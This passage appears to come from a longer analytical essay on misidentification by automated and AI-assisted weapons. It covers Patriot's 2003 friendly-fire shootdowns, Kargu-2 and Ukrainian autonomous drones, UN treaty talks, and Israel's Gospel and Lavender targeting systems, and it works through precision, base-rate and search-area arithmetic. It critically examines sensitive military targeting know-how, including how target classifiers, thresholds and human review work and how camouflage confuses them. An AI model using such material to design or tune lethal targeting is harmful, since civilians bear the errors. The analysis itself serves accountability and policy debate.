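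Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a longstanding critic of Patriot, had proposed a mechanism for such a track. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, considers two similar radars working close together. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If a pulse from the second radar bounces off the aircraft and reaches the first radar slightly later, the first may treat it as an echo from something further away. The error in distance is

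(c × dt + dR) / 2,

where c is the speed of light, dt is the delay between the two pulses and dR is any difference in the length of their paths. The radar halves the total because it assumes that the pulse went out and back. With equal paths and a delay of 0.1 milliseconds, the false target appears 15 kilometres behind the aircraft. It lies on the same line of sight, so it also appears higher. Postol calculated that for certain aircraft altitudes and distances between radars, its height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a ballistic missile.

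Postol called this a guess, and he had no access to the batteries' data. Hawley's mention of radar interference fits his guess but does not confirm the details. If Postol was right, the second battery's report was poor corroboration, because radars that interfere with each other do not provide independent evidence.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot fire units in the 30 days of the war. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of those engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* adds that batteries did not engage six other missiles because of where they were going to land. The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success.

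It also put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. With so many aircraft and batteries, it said, Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so that "even very-low-probability failures could result in regrettable fratricide incidents" (fratricide is the military's word for killing one's own side). If each of the 60 units had observed each flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and two wrongful shootdowns would be one error in 1.2 million. This figure is rough because most flights never came near most batteries, and a battery could examine one aircraft many times.

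Nine of the eleven engagements were correct, a precision of 82 percent, which is far better than SKYNET could plausibly have achieved. If Iraq had fired a hundred missiles and the batteries had hit them all, precision would have risen to 98 percent with the same two errors and the same three airmen killed. The base rate of enemy aircraft was zero, because no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that almost by definition any aircraft over Iraq was American or British, and that if crews could not tell a missile from an aircraft, they needed much more restrictive rules.

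The ratio also makes a silent transponder weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile. If IFF had failed on 1 percent of coalition flights, friendly aircraft would have been unable to answer on 410 flights, compared with nine ballistic missiles in the defended areas. The actual failure rate is not public, but the Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) also rated the reliability of electronic identification as low ("low reliability").

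Ordinary testing would be unlikely to expose errors this rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system errs less than once in 1.2 million observations, testers would need about 3.6 million independent trials without an error. The Los Angeles Times counted four operational tests of the PAC-3 before the war. In 2005 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, wrote that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

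### What the inquiries recommended and what changed

The Defense Science Board wanted the military to repair Mode 4, create safe return corridors for aircraft, and connect air-defence systems so that each battery received data from other sensors. It also wanted new software, displays and training to give operators more control over the battery. It accepted that largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but found it poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft. Hawley agrees that people cannot keep up with a mass attack unaided.

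The RAF board made 12 recommendations. Those in the published summary include research into how the Tornado's IFF fails and closer coordination between airspace planners and those who run operations. The commander of RAF Strike Command added a check of every aircraft's IFF after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Britain could not rewrite Patriot's criteria. The board asked that the American investigators receive its full report and that British liaison officers follow up on what the United States did.

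The US Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, made the quickest change. After the F/A-18 was lost, it withdrew their authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this in effect took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get approval. Iraq fired no more missiles, so nobody learned what harm the restriction would have done. The Air Force still held the authority to approve firing when Hawley wrote in 2017.

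The Army added oversight to firing decisions, included similar incidents in training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that the system can be wrong. He argues that before the war it had encouraged what the general who commissioned his study called "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley repeats the phrase in *Not by widgets alone*, published in Armed Forces Journal. But he found that the Army had not lengthened training substantially, that operators still moved on before becoming proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

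The US Navy made the same basic mistake with a different weapon in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and shot it down (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment*, 2025). An officer aboard gave the order to cease fire almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement (Marine Corps Times, *Five minutes of chaos*, 2025).

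### Why investigators could reconstruct the shootdowns

Early reports conflicted over whether Iraqi or American fire had brought down the F/A-18, but the coalition knew who was missing, and nobody could argue that White, Main or Williams had been a legitimate target. When strangers are killed on enemy territory, investigators can spend much of an inquiry on whether the dead were legitimate targets.

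The RAF board also had the Tornado's wreckage and flight data recorder, which it could compare with the criteria in Patriot's computer. It knew what symbol the operators had seen and that their IFF query had gone unanswered. The battery's crew had survived, and the board had statements from British and American witnesses. It credited the US Army's cooperation for the accuracy of its findings. Britain was an ally that had lost two airmen, so it was in a stronger position to ask for the attacker's records than the governments of most victims of mistaken strikes.

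Even so, the Defense Science Board often found too little data to establish the exact causes. Its full report is classified, and Britain published only a summary of the RAF inquiry, which omits the numerical limits that defined an anti-radiation missile.

The public record on the F/A-18 is even thinner. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary, partly because its commander had asked for a review. Its spokeswoman did not know the outcome of that review. She said that no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought the reprimand was undeserved because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The two accounts also leave unclear whether anyone knowingly ordered a launch.

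The public inquiries do not report how often Patriot misclassified a friendly aircraft without firing. From the two shootdowns alone, an outsider cannot tell whether the software was nearly always right or operators caught most of its errors.

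## Weapons that find their own target: the Kargu-2 in Libya and AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Unlike a Patriot battery, which fires at objects that fly into its radar's view, some drones fly out and search for a target. Many of them are loitering munitions, which carry a warhead, circle over an area and dive on their target. In autonomous mode, nobody approves each strike. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who launches the weapon may therefore not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. In effect, that person approves an attack on anything that fits the target profile, anywhere the drone can reach, for as long as it stays in the air.

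### How area and flight time multiply the errors

Suppose a drone can watch the whole of an area A. There are d civilian objects per square kilometre at the start, and a more arrive per square kilometre each hour. If the software wrongly matches a share f of them, the expected number of false matches in T hours is

f × A × (d + aT).

Doubling a circle's radius quadruples its area and, if civilian objects are evenly spread, the number of them that could match.

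In an invented example, an army sends a drone to find a single rocket launcher in farmland with ten civilian trucks per square kilometre. The software recognises the launcher 80 percent of the time and mistakes 2 percent of trucks for launchers. The drone searches a circle with the launcher near its centre. If the radius is 1 kilometre, the circle contains about 31 trucks, which produce 0.6 false matches on average. If the radius is 2 kilometres, there are 126 trucks and 2.5 false matches. The launcher accounts for 56 percent of the expected matches in the small circle and 24 percent in the large one. A single-use drone can strike only once, so what it hits depends on what it comes across first, but a wider search makes it more likely to hit a truck.

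Searching for longer also produces more false matches. If ten more trucks per square kilometre arrive each hour, searching the large circle for an hour raises the total to 251 trucks and five false matches. The launcher may also drive away during that hour, and then every match will be false. A short battery life limits how long the weapon can search and how much area it can cover, even if nobody sets a boundary.

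Civilian objects are rarely spread evenly, so doubling the radius around a depot outside a town could bring in the whole town and multiply the number of civilian objects by far more than four. Launching more drones can also repeat the same error, because they probably all run the same software. If one misidentifies a truck, the others are likely to do so too.

### What the UN experts wrote about the Kargu-2

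The best-known claim that such a weapon hunted people comes from a few lines that the UN Panel of Experts on Libya published in March 2021. They describe fighting near Tripoli a year earlier, when forces of the UN-backed government, supported by Turkey, were driving back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the main passage. The Panel wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It named uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous systems had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

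The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone made by STM, a Turkish state-owned company. It can operate autonomously or under manual control, according to KPBS (2021), so its presence in Libya does not show which mode its operators used. The Panel's wording doesn't show this either, because the word "or" makes it unclear which weapons attacked the convoys, and a drone that can attack without a data link may still have had one.

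The Panel did not establish that an autonomous attack killed anyone. It reported that Haftar's forces suffered significant casualties, but it said that uncrewed aircraft and autonomous weapons together had harassed them. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) therefore calls the episode a "possible use", and Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) notes that the Panel did not specify any deaths. A press report in the AI Incident Database says that the finding takes up very little of the Panel's 548-page report, and that the UN declined to comment.

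STM had described the Kargu as using machine learning to classify objects and to "select and engage" targets, with up to 20 drones working together, according to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*. After the Panel's report came out, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, as Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported. STM had a commercial reason to make the first claim and a reputational reason to make the second. The two claims are compatible if the software finds and follows a target but an operator has to authorise the attack. However, the denial is hard to reconcile with the Panel's statement about how the weapons were programmed.

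### Why wreckage alone does not settle the question

Investigators can usually identify a drone's model from its wreckage, and they may find a camera and a processor capable of recognising objects. But if the same hardware supports both manual control and autonomous targeting, the wreckage doesn't show whether an operator steered the drone or it selected its own target.

To establish what happened in Libya, investigators would need the mode set at launch, the drone's record of what it detected and when it locked on, and its last video frames. The control station's log would show whether an operator sent an attack command. Recordings of radio traffic would help, though a silent link could also mean that someone was jamming it. Investigators would then have to match the time and place of the attack to a particular casualty. The people who launched the drones would have held most of these records,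 and an explosion may have destroyed the rest.

### Two kinds of AI guidance in Ukraine

Reports of "AI drones" in Ukraine refer to two kinds of system. In the older kind, a remote pilot selects the target and software steers the drone for the final stretch. This terminal guidance, often called "last mile" targeting, can complete an attack after jamming has cut the pilot's link. In the newer kind, people choose an area and a type of object, and the drone's software selects the specific target. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times article, reports that both Russia and Ukraine used terminal guidance before fully autonomous drones appeared.

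With terminal guidance, a person picks the target and the software searches only the part of the picture around it. The pilot may still pick the wrong lorry, or the software may lose the right one behind a tree and lock on to the car beside it. When the software selects the target, it can choose any object in the area that fits the profile, so the risk of error grows with the area it searches and the time it spends searching.

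Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and uses them at the front. He told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He thought it suited large offensives against targets in the open. He said an operator always commands the final strike, to protect civilians, and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the outlet said the same.

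These are manufacturers' claims, without published test data. Matviyuk's figure is only a hit rate, and none of the developers gave a rate for mistaken locks or attacks on decoys.

Camouflage can still raise the share of matches that are errors. In the invented example, if it halves the chance of recognising the launcher from 80 to 40 percent, the launcher's share of expected matches falls from 56 to 39 percent in the small circle and from 24 to 14 percent in the large one.

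A high confidence score gives limited protection against errors if the software was trained on unsuitable data. According to Military Times, an experimental US Air Force targeting program in 2021 was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, though its confidence score was 90 percent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the result, blamed the training data. If an autonomous weapon had relied on those scores, even a high confidence threshold might have let most of the errors through.

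Defenders can exploit this weakness. In the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, they have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, and hung about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. It is unknown how well the sheeting works. If it does hide a tank, the drone might miss, or it might select something else nearby as its target.

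### The Zaporizhzhia strike, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the city, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and a forensic team told Kramer that operators had sent the drone to that station, and that its software then selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

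Investigators found a Jetson Orin in the drone, a small computer made by the US company Nvidia that sells for a few hundred dollars. Its contents were not encrypted. Ukrainian officials said they could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course, and code showing which kinds of object it had been trained to attack, including propane tanks. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, which covers the same investigation, reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which gave off radio signals.

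Some of these clues have other possible explanations. A drone without an antenna might follow a programmed route, as Antena 3 notes. Such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip, but the chip also handled navigation by landmarks, so finding one doesn't prove that the drone selected its own target. Some Russian tests with another drone, the V2U, involved only terminal guidance. The target-recognition code is therefore the most important evidence, and a log showing that the code had locked on to something that day would strengthen it.

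Only part of the case has been independently confirmed. Reporters saw the remains of two other drones, which had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules inside were its own. The interpretation of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is a party to the war. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* cites Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, as saying that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, if the findings are confirmed.

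Even if the Ukrainian account is right, the deaths occurred because the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach and exploded near people sheltering below, not because of a false positive. Had it reached the petrol station's tanks, the match would have been correct, and a more accurate classifier would have made the drone more likely to hit them. The people who prepared it had specified an object normally found at civilian petrol stations, and sent it to one in a city. Local air-defence officials say that Russian tests have also aimed at fuel pumps and military recruitment centres.

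Ukraine has also used autonomous drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, said that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that it killed no civilians. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. The companies that promised Military Times that a human would make the decision may well keep that promise, but it doesn't cover every Ukrainian drone.

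Some experts told Kramer that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because an artillery shell or unguided bomb has no way to identify what it is about to hit. A missile sent to outdated coordinates, as apparently happened at Minab, has the same weakness. The argument is strongest when a person chooses a specific target and the software can only call off the attack. It is weaker when the software can also choose a different target, because a searching drone may fly kilometres to a false match, while a shell that misses lands near its aim point.

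### The limits the Red Cross proposes

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and a ban on those that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons under restrictions, several of which correspond to terms in the calculation of a search.

The ICRC's proposed limit on target types would confine these weapons to objects such as tanks, which are military objectives by their nature. A lorry or a fuel tank may become a military objective through its use, but a camera can seldom show how it is being used. Limits on area and duration would reduce the number of objects a weapon could encounter and make it more likely that what the commander knew at launch was still true when the weapon attacked. A limit on scale would restrict how many attacks could follow from one decision. The ICRC also wants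 to keep these weapons away from places where civilians are present, and to ensure that people can supervise them and switch them off.

Each limit deals with a different error. An area limit would have done little at Zaporizhzhia, where the operators had already chosen one petrol station. Either the limit on target types or the exclusion of places with civilians would have ruled out that attack. In the farmland example, a smaller radius would help a great deal. Area limits depend on navigation, which jamming can disrupt. An inspector who examines a drone before a war also cannot be sure that nobody will change its settings later.

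### The UN talks after November 2026

States have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Decisions require consensus, so a single state can block them.

A group of government experts agreed on a text on 4 September 2026. It contains elements for a future instrument but leaves the legal form open, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht* reports that the text also defines lethal autonomous weapons, which the states had long been unable to agree on how to define. Campaigners then asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, as set out in Human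 Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations.

They did not get that mandate. The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument within two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

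About 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The ICRC says 163 states backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee in October to negotiate an instrument. The counts may differ because an instrument need not be binding. The campaign group Lex International also lists India among the main opponents of negotiations.

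ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the opponents mainly objected to making an agreement legally binding. In earlier rounds, the United States and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The United States, which has its own Pentagon directive on them, has also argued that autonomous functions can spare civilians by making attacks more precise. Critics think leading developers simply want to avoid restrictions. Existing law does apply, but it sets no maximum search area or flight time, so commanders must work out for themselves how wide a search they can justify.

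Russia also raised procedural objections that led to some formal sessions being cancelled, diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Some observers and former military officials now want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single country could veto the result. A treaty negotiated that way could be stricter, but it would not bind military powers that refused to join.

Either route would leave out decision-support systems, such as those Israel has used in Gaza. Prompt Media warns against confusing these systems with autonomous weapons.

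## The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used several decision-support systems in Gaza after 7 October 2023, when a Hamas-led attack on southern Israel killed about 1,200 people. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other sites to attack. Lavender scores people by how likely they are to be militants. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined both, along with a phone-tracking tool that monitored the evacuation of northern Gaza and another called "Where's Daddy?".

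Most of the public detail about the Gospel and Lavender comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on six intelligence officers who served in the war and had worked with such systems. Abraham names none of them. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) reports much the same, but it adds little independent confirmation because Abraham had shared the six officers' accounts with the newspaper.

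### The Gospel and the supply of targets

Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the Israeli air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks of strikes in 2014 and after 10 days in 2021. In 2019 the army set up a Targets Administrative Division, with hundreds of officers and soldiers, to find targets faster with the help of AI. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the division produced 100 new targets a day in May 2021, whereas the army had at times produced 50 a year in Gaza.

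The comparison probably overstates the change. Fifty a year must describe a quiet period, since the army struck more than 5,000 targets in 2014. A lecturer interviewed by the US broadcaster NPR estimated that the Gospel itself could produce about 200 targets in 10 to 12 days, or roughly 17 to 20 a day. Kochavi's figure may be higher because he was describing the whole division. Even the lower figure is a large increase, because the same lecturer thought 20 intelligence officers would need 300 days to find 50 to 100 targets.

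The number of targets struck also rose sharply in 2023:

| Campaign | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

These totals come from +972 Magazine, which took the last one from the IDF. They don't show how many of the targets came from the Gospel, and the 2023 war was also a much larger operation in other ways. But earlier that year, a senior official in charge of the target bank told the Jerusalem Post that AI had for the first time let the military generate targets faster than it attacked them.

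On 2 November 2023, the IDF said that the Gospel used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace" and worked by improving intelligence material. A senior intelligence official added that the resulting strikes were precise and did great damage to the enemy and minimal damage to non-combatants. Wood and colleagues report that Israel also says a human operator must approve every lethal or destructive action.

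The former intelligence officer whose description became the title of the first investigation said that the emphasis was on quantity rather than quality, and that a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to look for long. Someone who had worked in the targets division said that staff followed a checklist and that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. These accounts agree with the official one on the speed and the presence of a human reviewer, but differ on how much the reviewer did.

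There appears to be no public error rate for the Gospel. After the 2021 fighting, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a US policy group, reported that the system's training data covered targets but not non-targets, because the army had discarded intelligence on candidates that analysts rejected. Those rejected candidates are the most useful negative examples, since they looked enough like targets for someone to examine them. A classifier trained without them is likely to propose similar sites again. The group's vice-president hoped that the army had since corrected this.

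### What made a building a target

The sources in the first investigation sorted the targets into four categories. Tactical targets included armed cells, weapons stores, rocket launchers and headquarters. Underground targets were mainly tunnels, some of them beneath homes. "Power targets" were high-rises and public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices. The fourth category was the homes of suspected operatives of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad (PIJ), another armed group.

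The IDF counted 1,329 power targets among the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days. Three sources who had previously planned or carried out such strikes said the purpose was to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. The air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, told reporters that every attack had a legitimate military target, but also said the air force was striking whole neighbourhoods on a large scale and not surgically.

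A former intelligence official told +972 Magazine that every building in Gaza had some connection with Hamas. If that was true, a target specification as loose as "a building connected with Hamas" would match almost any building, and software that followed it would rarely make a mistake, so its precision would be close to 100 percent. That precision would not show that the buildings were lawful targets, because a connection with Hamas does not by itself make a building a military objective.

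The sources linked the Gospel most directly to operatives' homes. Senior Hamas officials go into tunnels when fighting starts, so the people the army could still find at home were mostly junior. A security official who worked on targets said the army did not regularly mark junior members' homes in earlier wars, but he believed it now marked the homes of operatives of any rank.

Each target file included an estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill. Under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could attack any target with an estimate of five or fewer. This limit was separate from any score for how likely the target was to be genuine. By raising it, a commander could make a batch of existing targets available for attack without any new intelligence about the people who lived at those sites.

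### How Lavender scored people

According to +972 Magazine, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or PIJ. Developers trained it on data about known operatives, and it then searched for other people with similar features.

The Guardian notes that the officers' published accounts do not include details of the training data or how the program reached its results. The best indication of the inputs is *The Human-Machine Team*, a book that the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, published under a pen name in 2021. He does not mention Lavender, but he describes a similar "target machine" that combines phone data, social media connections, photographs and battlefield information. His examples of incriminating features include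 belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often.

The war would have weakened some of these proxies. By late November 2023 the fighting had displaced 1.7 million people within Gaza, according to UN figures. If Lavender treated frequent changes of address as suspicious, most of the population now had a trait that only a minority had before the war. One officer made a similar point about phones, which people lost, lent or gave to relatives all the time.

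The training labels also caused errors. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, and that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely enough to include civil-defence workers. He did not consider these people militants. Mislabelling a rescue worker puts that worker at risk and trains the classifier to treat people with similar calling patterns as resembling militants. Because the system then scored nearly everyone in Gaza, a few bad labels could have affected many people whom nobody had labelled.

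Officers said Lavender sometimes wrongly marked police officers, civil-defence workers and militants' relatives because their communications resembled those of known operatives. They said it also marked people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. Better training labels might have reduced the errors involving police and civil-defence workers, but the confusion over names and phones came from the records that linked data to people.

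### The movable threshold and the 37,000 names

Four of the six officers said that Lavender at one point marked about 37,000 people. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that this was the peak and that the number changed constantly. He said that on days when too few people scored high enough, officers attacked at a lower threshold, while superiors shouted at them to bring more targets.

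B. also said that the number depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. Under a broad definition, he said, the system began to flag civil-defence workers and police officers. He thought it a shame to waste bombs on them, because they helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers.

He seems to have been describing two different changes, a lower threshold and a broader definition. Under the broader definition, a police officer whom an analyst would have counted as an error a week earlier might count as a correct match. The peak figure alone doesn't show which change produced it. To tell, an auditor would need the score threshold and the definition in force on each day.

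### What 10 percent of 37,000 can mean

For about the first two weeks of the war, the army used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found it right in 90 percent of cases. After that, according to the officers, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring anyone to examine the raw intelligence behind each name.

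The staff sampled people whom Lavender had already marked, so the 90 percent figure estimates precision, the share of marked people who were correctly identified. Applied to the peak list of 37,000 people, it implies that Lavender misidentified 3,700. The Lieber Institute similarly concludes that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians as members of Hamas.

Even if 10 percent of the people marked are marked in error, the share of all residents wrongly marked can be very small. Wrongly marking 3,700 people out of 2.3 million gives a false-positive rate of about 0.16 percent, close to the 0.18 percent that the NSA reported for one version of SKYNET. At that rate, a search for a few couriers among 55 million phone identifiers would produce almost only errors. But militants may have made up one or two percent of Gaza's population, a large enough share for a list to be mostly correct.

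The estimate of 3,700 depends on the size and quality of the sample. If the staff checked 300 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate would be about 7 to 14 percent, or 2,600 to 5,100 people on the peak list. A larger sample would narrow that range but wouldn't correct any bias in how the staff chose or judged the names.

The sample may not represent the list at its largest, because the threshold and the definition kept changing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the list had 20,000 names when staff took the sample and 90 percent were correct. If officers later lowered the threshold and added 17,000 names, only 60 percent of them correct, the full list would contain 8,800 errors and its precision would be 76 percent. Whatever the real numbers were, adding names with lower scores would probably have made the list less precise.

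It is also unclear what the check counted as correct. In one passage +972 Magazine describes the staff as checking affiliation with Hamas, and in another it treats the 10 percent as people who were not in the military wing at all. Hamas governed Gaza, so a clerk or a police officer could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. If the staff used the same loose definition as the people who labelled the training data, they would have counted a civil-defence worker as a correct identification. They may also have relied on the same phone records as the software and so repeated some of its mistakes.

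Outside estimates of the number of militants provide a rough test of the reported 90 percent precision. At that rate, the peak list would contain 33,300 real operatives. The Guardian gives pre-war US and Israeli estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 members for Hamas's military wing, which is below that figure. But Lavender also covered PIJ, and an Israeli intelligence database that journalists later obtained lists 47,653 members of the two groups' military wings. The reported precision is therefore possible, but it depends heavily on who counts as a member.

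The IDF has not released the sample, its size, the threshold at the time or the instructions to the checkers. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully assess the reported claims without access to the army's systems. The public evidence for the 10 percent figure is still the officers' account of one internal check, but the figure has entered the academic literature. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) lists it, along with loose target definitions and the integration of military systems, among the factors that expanded coercive power in Gaza.

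The number of people on the peak list is also not a count of deaths, since nobody has published how many marked people the army attacked. The sources disagree about how long the attacks on junior operatives lasted. One said the army bombed them en masse only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Others said the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and that everyone on them became a target for home tracking a few weeks into the war. If the first source was right, the army may never have attacked many of the people on the peak list.

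### The 20-second check

B. said that he checked dozens of targets a day and spent about 20 seconds on each. He checked that the person was a man, which he could do by listening to a voice. The military wings have no women, so a woman's voice suggested that the system had made a mistake. After that, bombing was permitted, subject to a check on how many civilians the strike would kill.

The check worked well when an operative had given his phone to his wife, because an officer would hear her and reject the target. A son or brother using the phone would pass. B. said that operatives often gave their phones to other men, and that this accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. The check also could not distinguish a fighter from a male police officer.

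This is automation bias with official approval. B. said that officers checked more carefully at first but stopped when the system kept being right. A reviewer who approves everything on a list that is 90 percent correct will usually be right, and he may never learn about the errors. Researchers have tested rushed review in laboratories, but here the procedure itself left little for a reviewer to notice.

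At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. Spending an hour on each name would have taken 100 officers 46 working days. That is a heavy workload, though perhaps not an impossible one for an army whose targets division had hundreds of staff. An officer who defended the practice said there was no time in war to build a case against every junior militant, so the army had to accept some mistaken attacks. This argument is stronger when a man is about to fire a rocket than when he is asleep at home and the army could keep watching him while someone read his file. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a target's low rank is a poor reason for checking less, because it also reduces the military advantage of killing him.

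### Finding men at home

Once officers had approved a name, software helped them find the person. Israel's surveillance systems linked individuals to family houses, and programs including "Where's Daddy?" sent an alert when a tracked person came home. An officer then marked the house for bombing. Several sources told +972 Magazine that the army chose to strike suspects at home, even when no military activity took place there, partly because they were easier to find.

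In the first two weeks, the tracking systems listed several thousand people, including members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank fighters and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. One source said the systems later listed everyone Lavender had marked, tens of thousands of people, including some minors. Another source said he had once added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Looking back, he thought this was a serious decision for someone of his rank to make.

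Tracking also added errors that the sample check may not have measured. Someone else may be carrying a correctly identified operative's phone, and a man who was at home when the alert arrived may have left before the bomb fell. The officers said that several strikes destroyed a house when the intended person was not inside. Suppose 90 percent of the names were correct, the phone was with the right person 90 percent of the time, and he was still at home 80 percent of the time. If these errors were independent, about 65 of every 100 strikes would hit a real operative.

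A strike on 10 October 2023 hit an apartment building in Gaza City's Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood and killed 40 people, most of them women and children. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was not there at the time. There is no public evidence that Lavender or a tracking tool played any part, and the strike came before the reported approval of Lavender's lists. The survivors could not have known whether the army had used old intelligence, received a false alert or decided to destroy the building even if he was not there.

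### What the software widened and what commanders widened

Before the war, the Israeli army used the term "human target" for a senior operative whom it could kill at home even with civilians around. An officer had to show that the person was senior and find out where he lived and when he was there. The Guardian's sources said that a legal adviser also approved the decision. After 7 October, according to the officers, the army extended the term to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank.

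Commanders made that change to the target specification. It created the demand for Lavender because, as B. explained, Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives and didn't know who they were. Lavender made the order practicable by scoring more people than any staff could have assessed individually. It also marked some people whom even the wider order did not cover, such as a man with an operative's old phone. It is harder to say whether marking police officers and civil-defence workers was a software error, because people had included some of them in the training data and had at times widened the definition of an operative.

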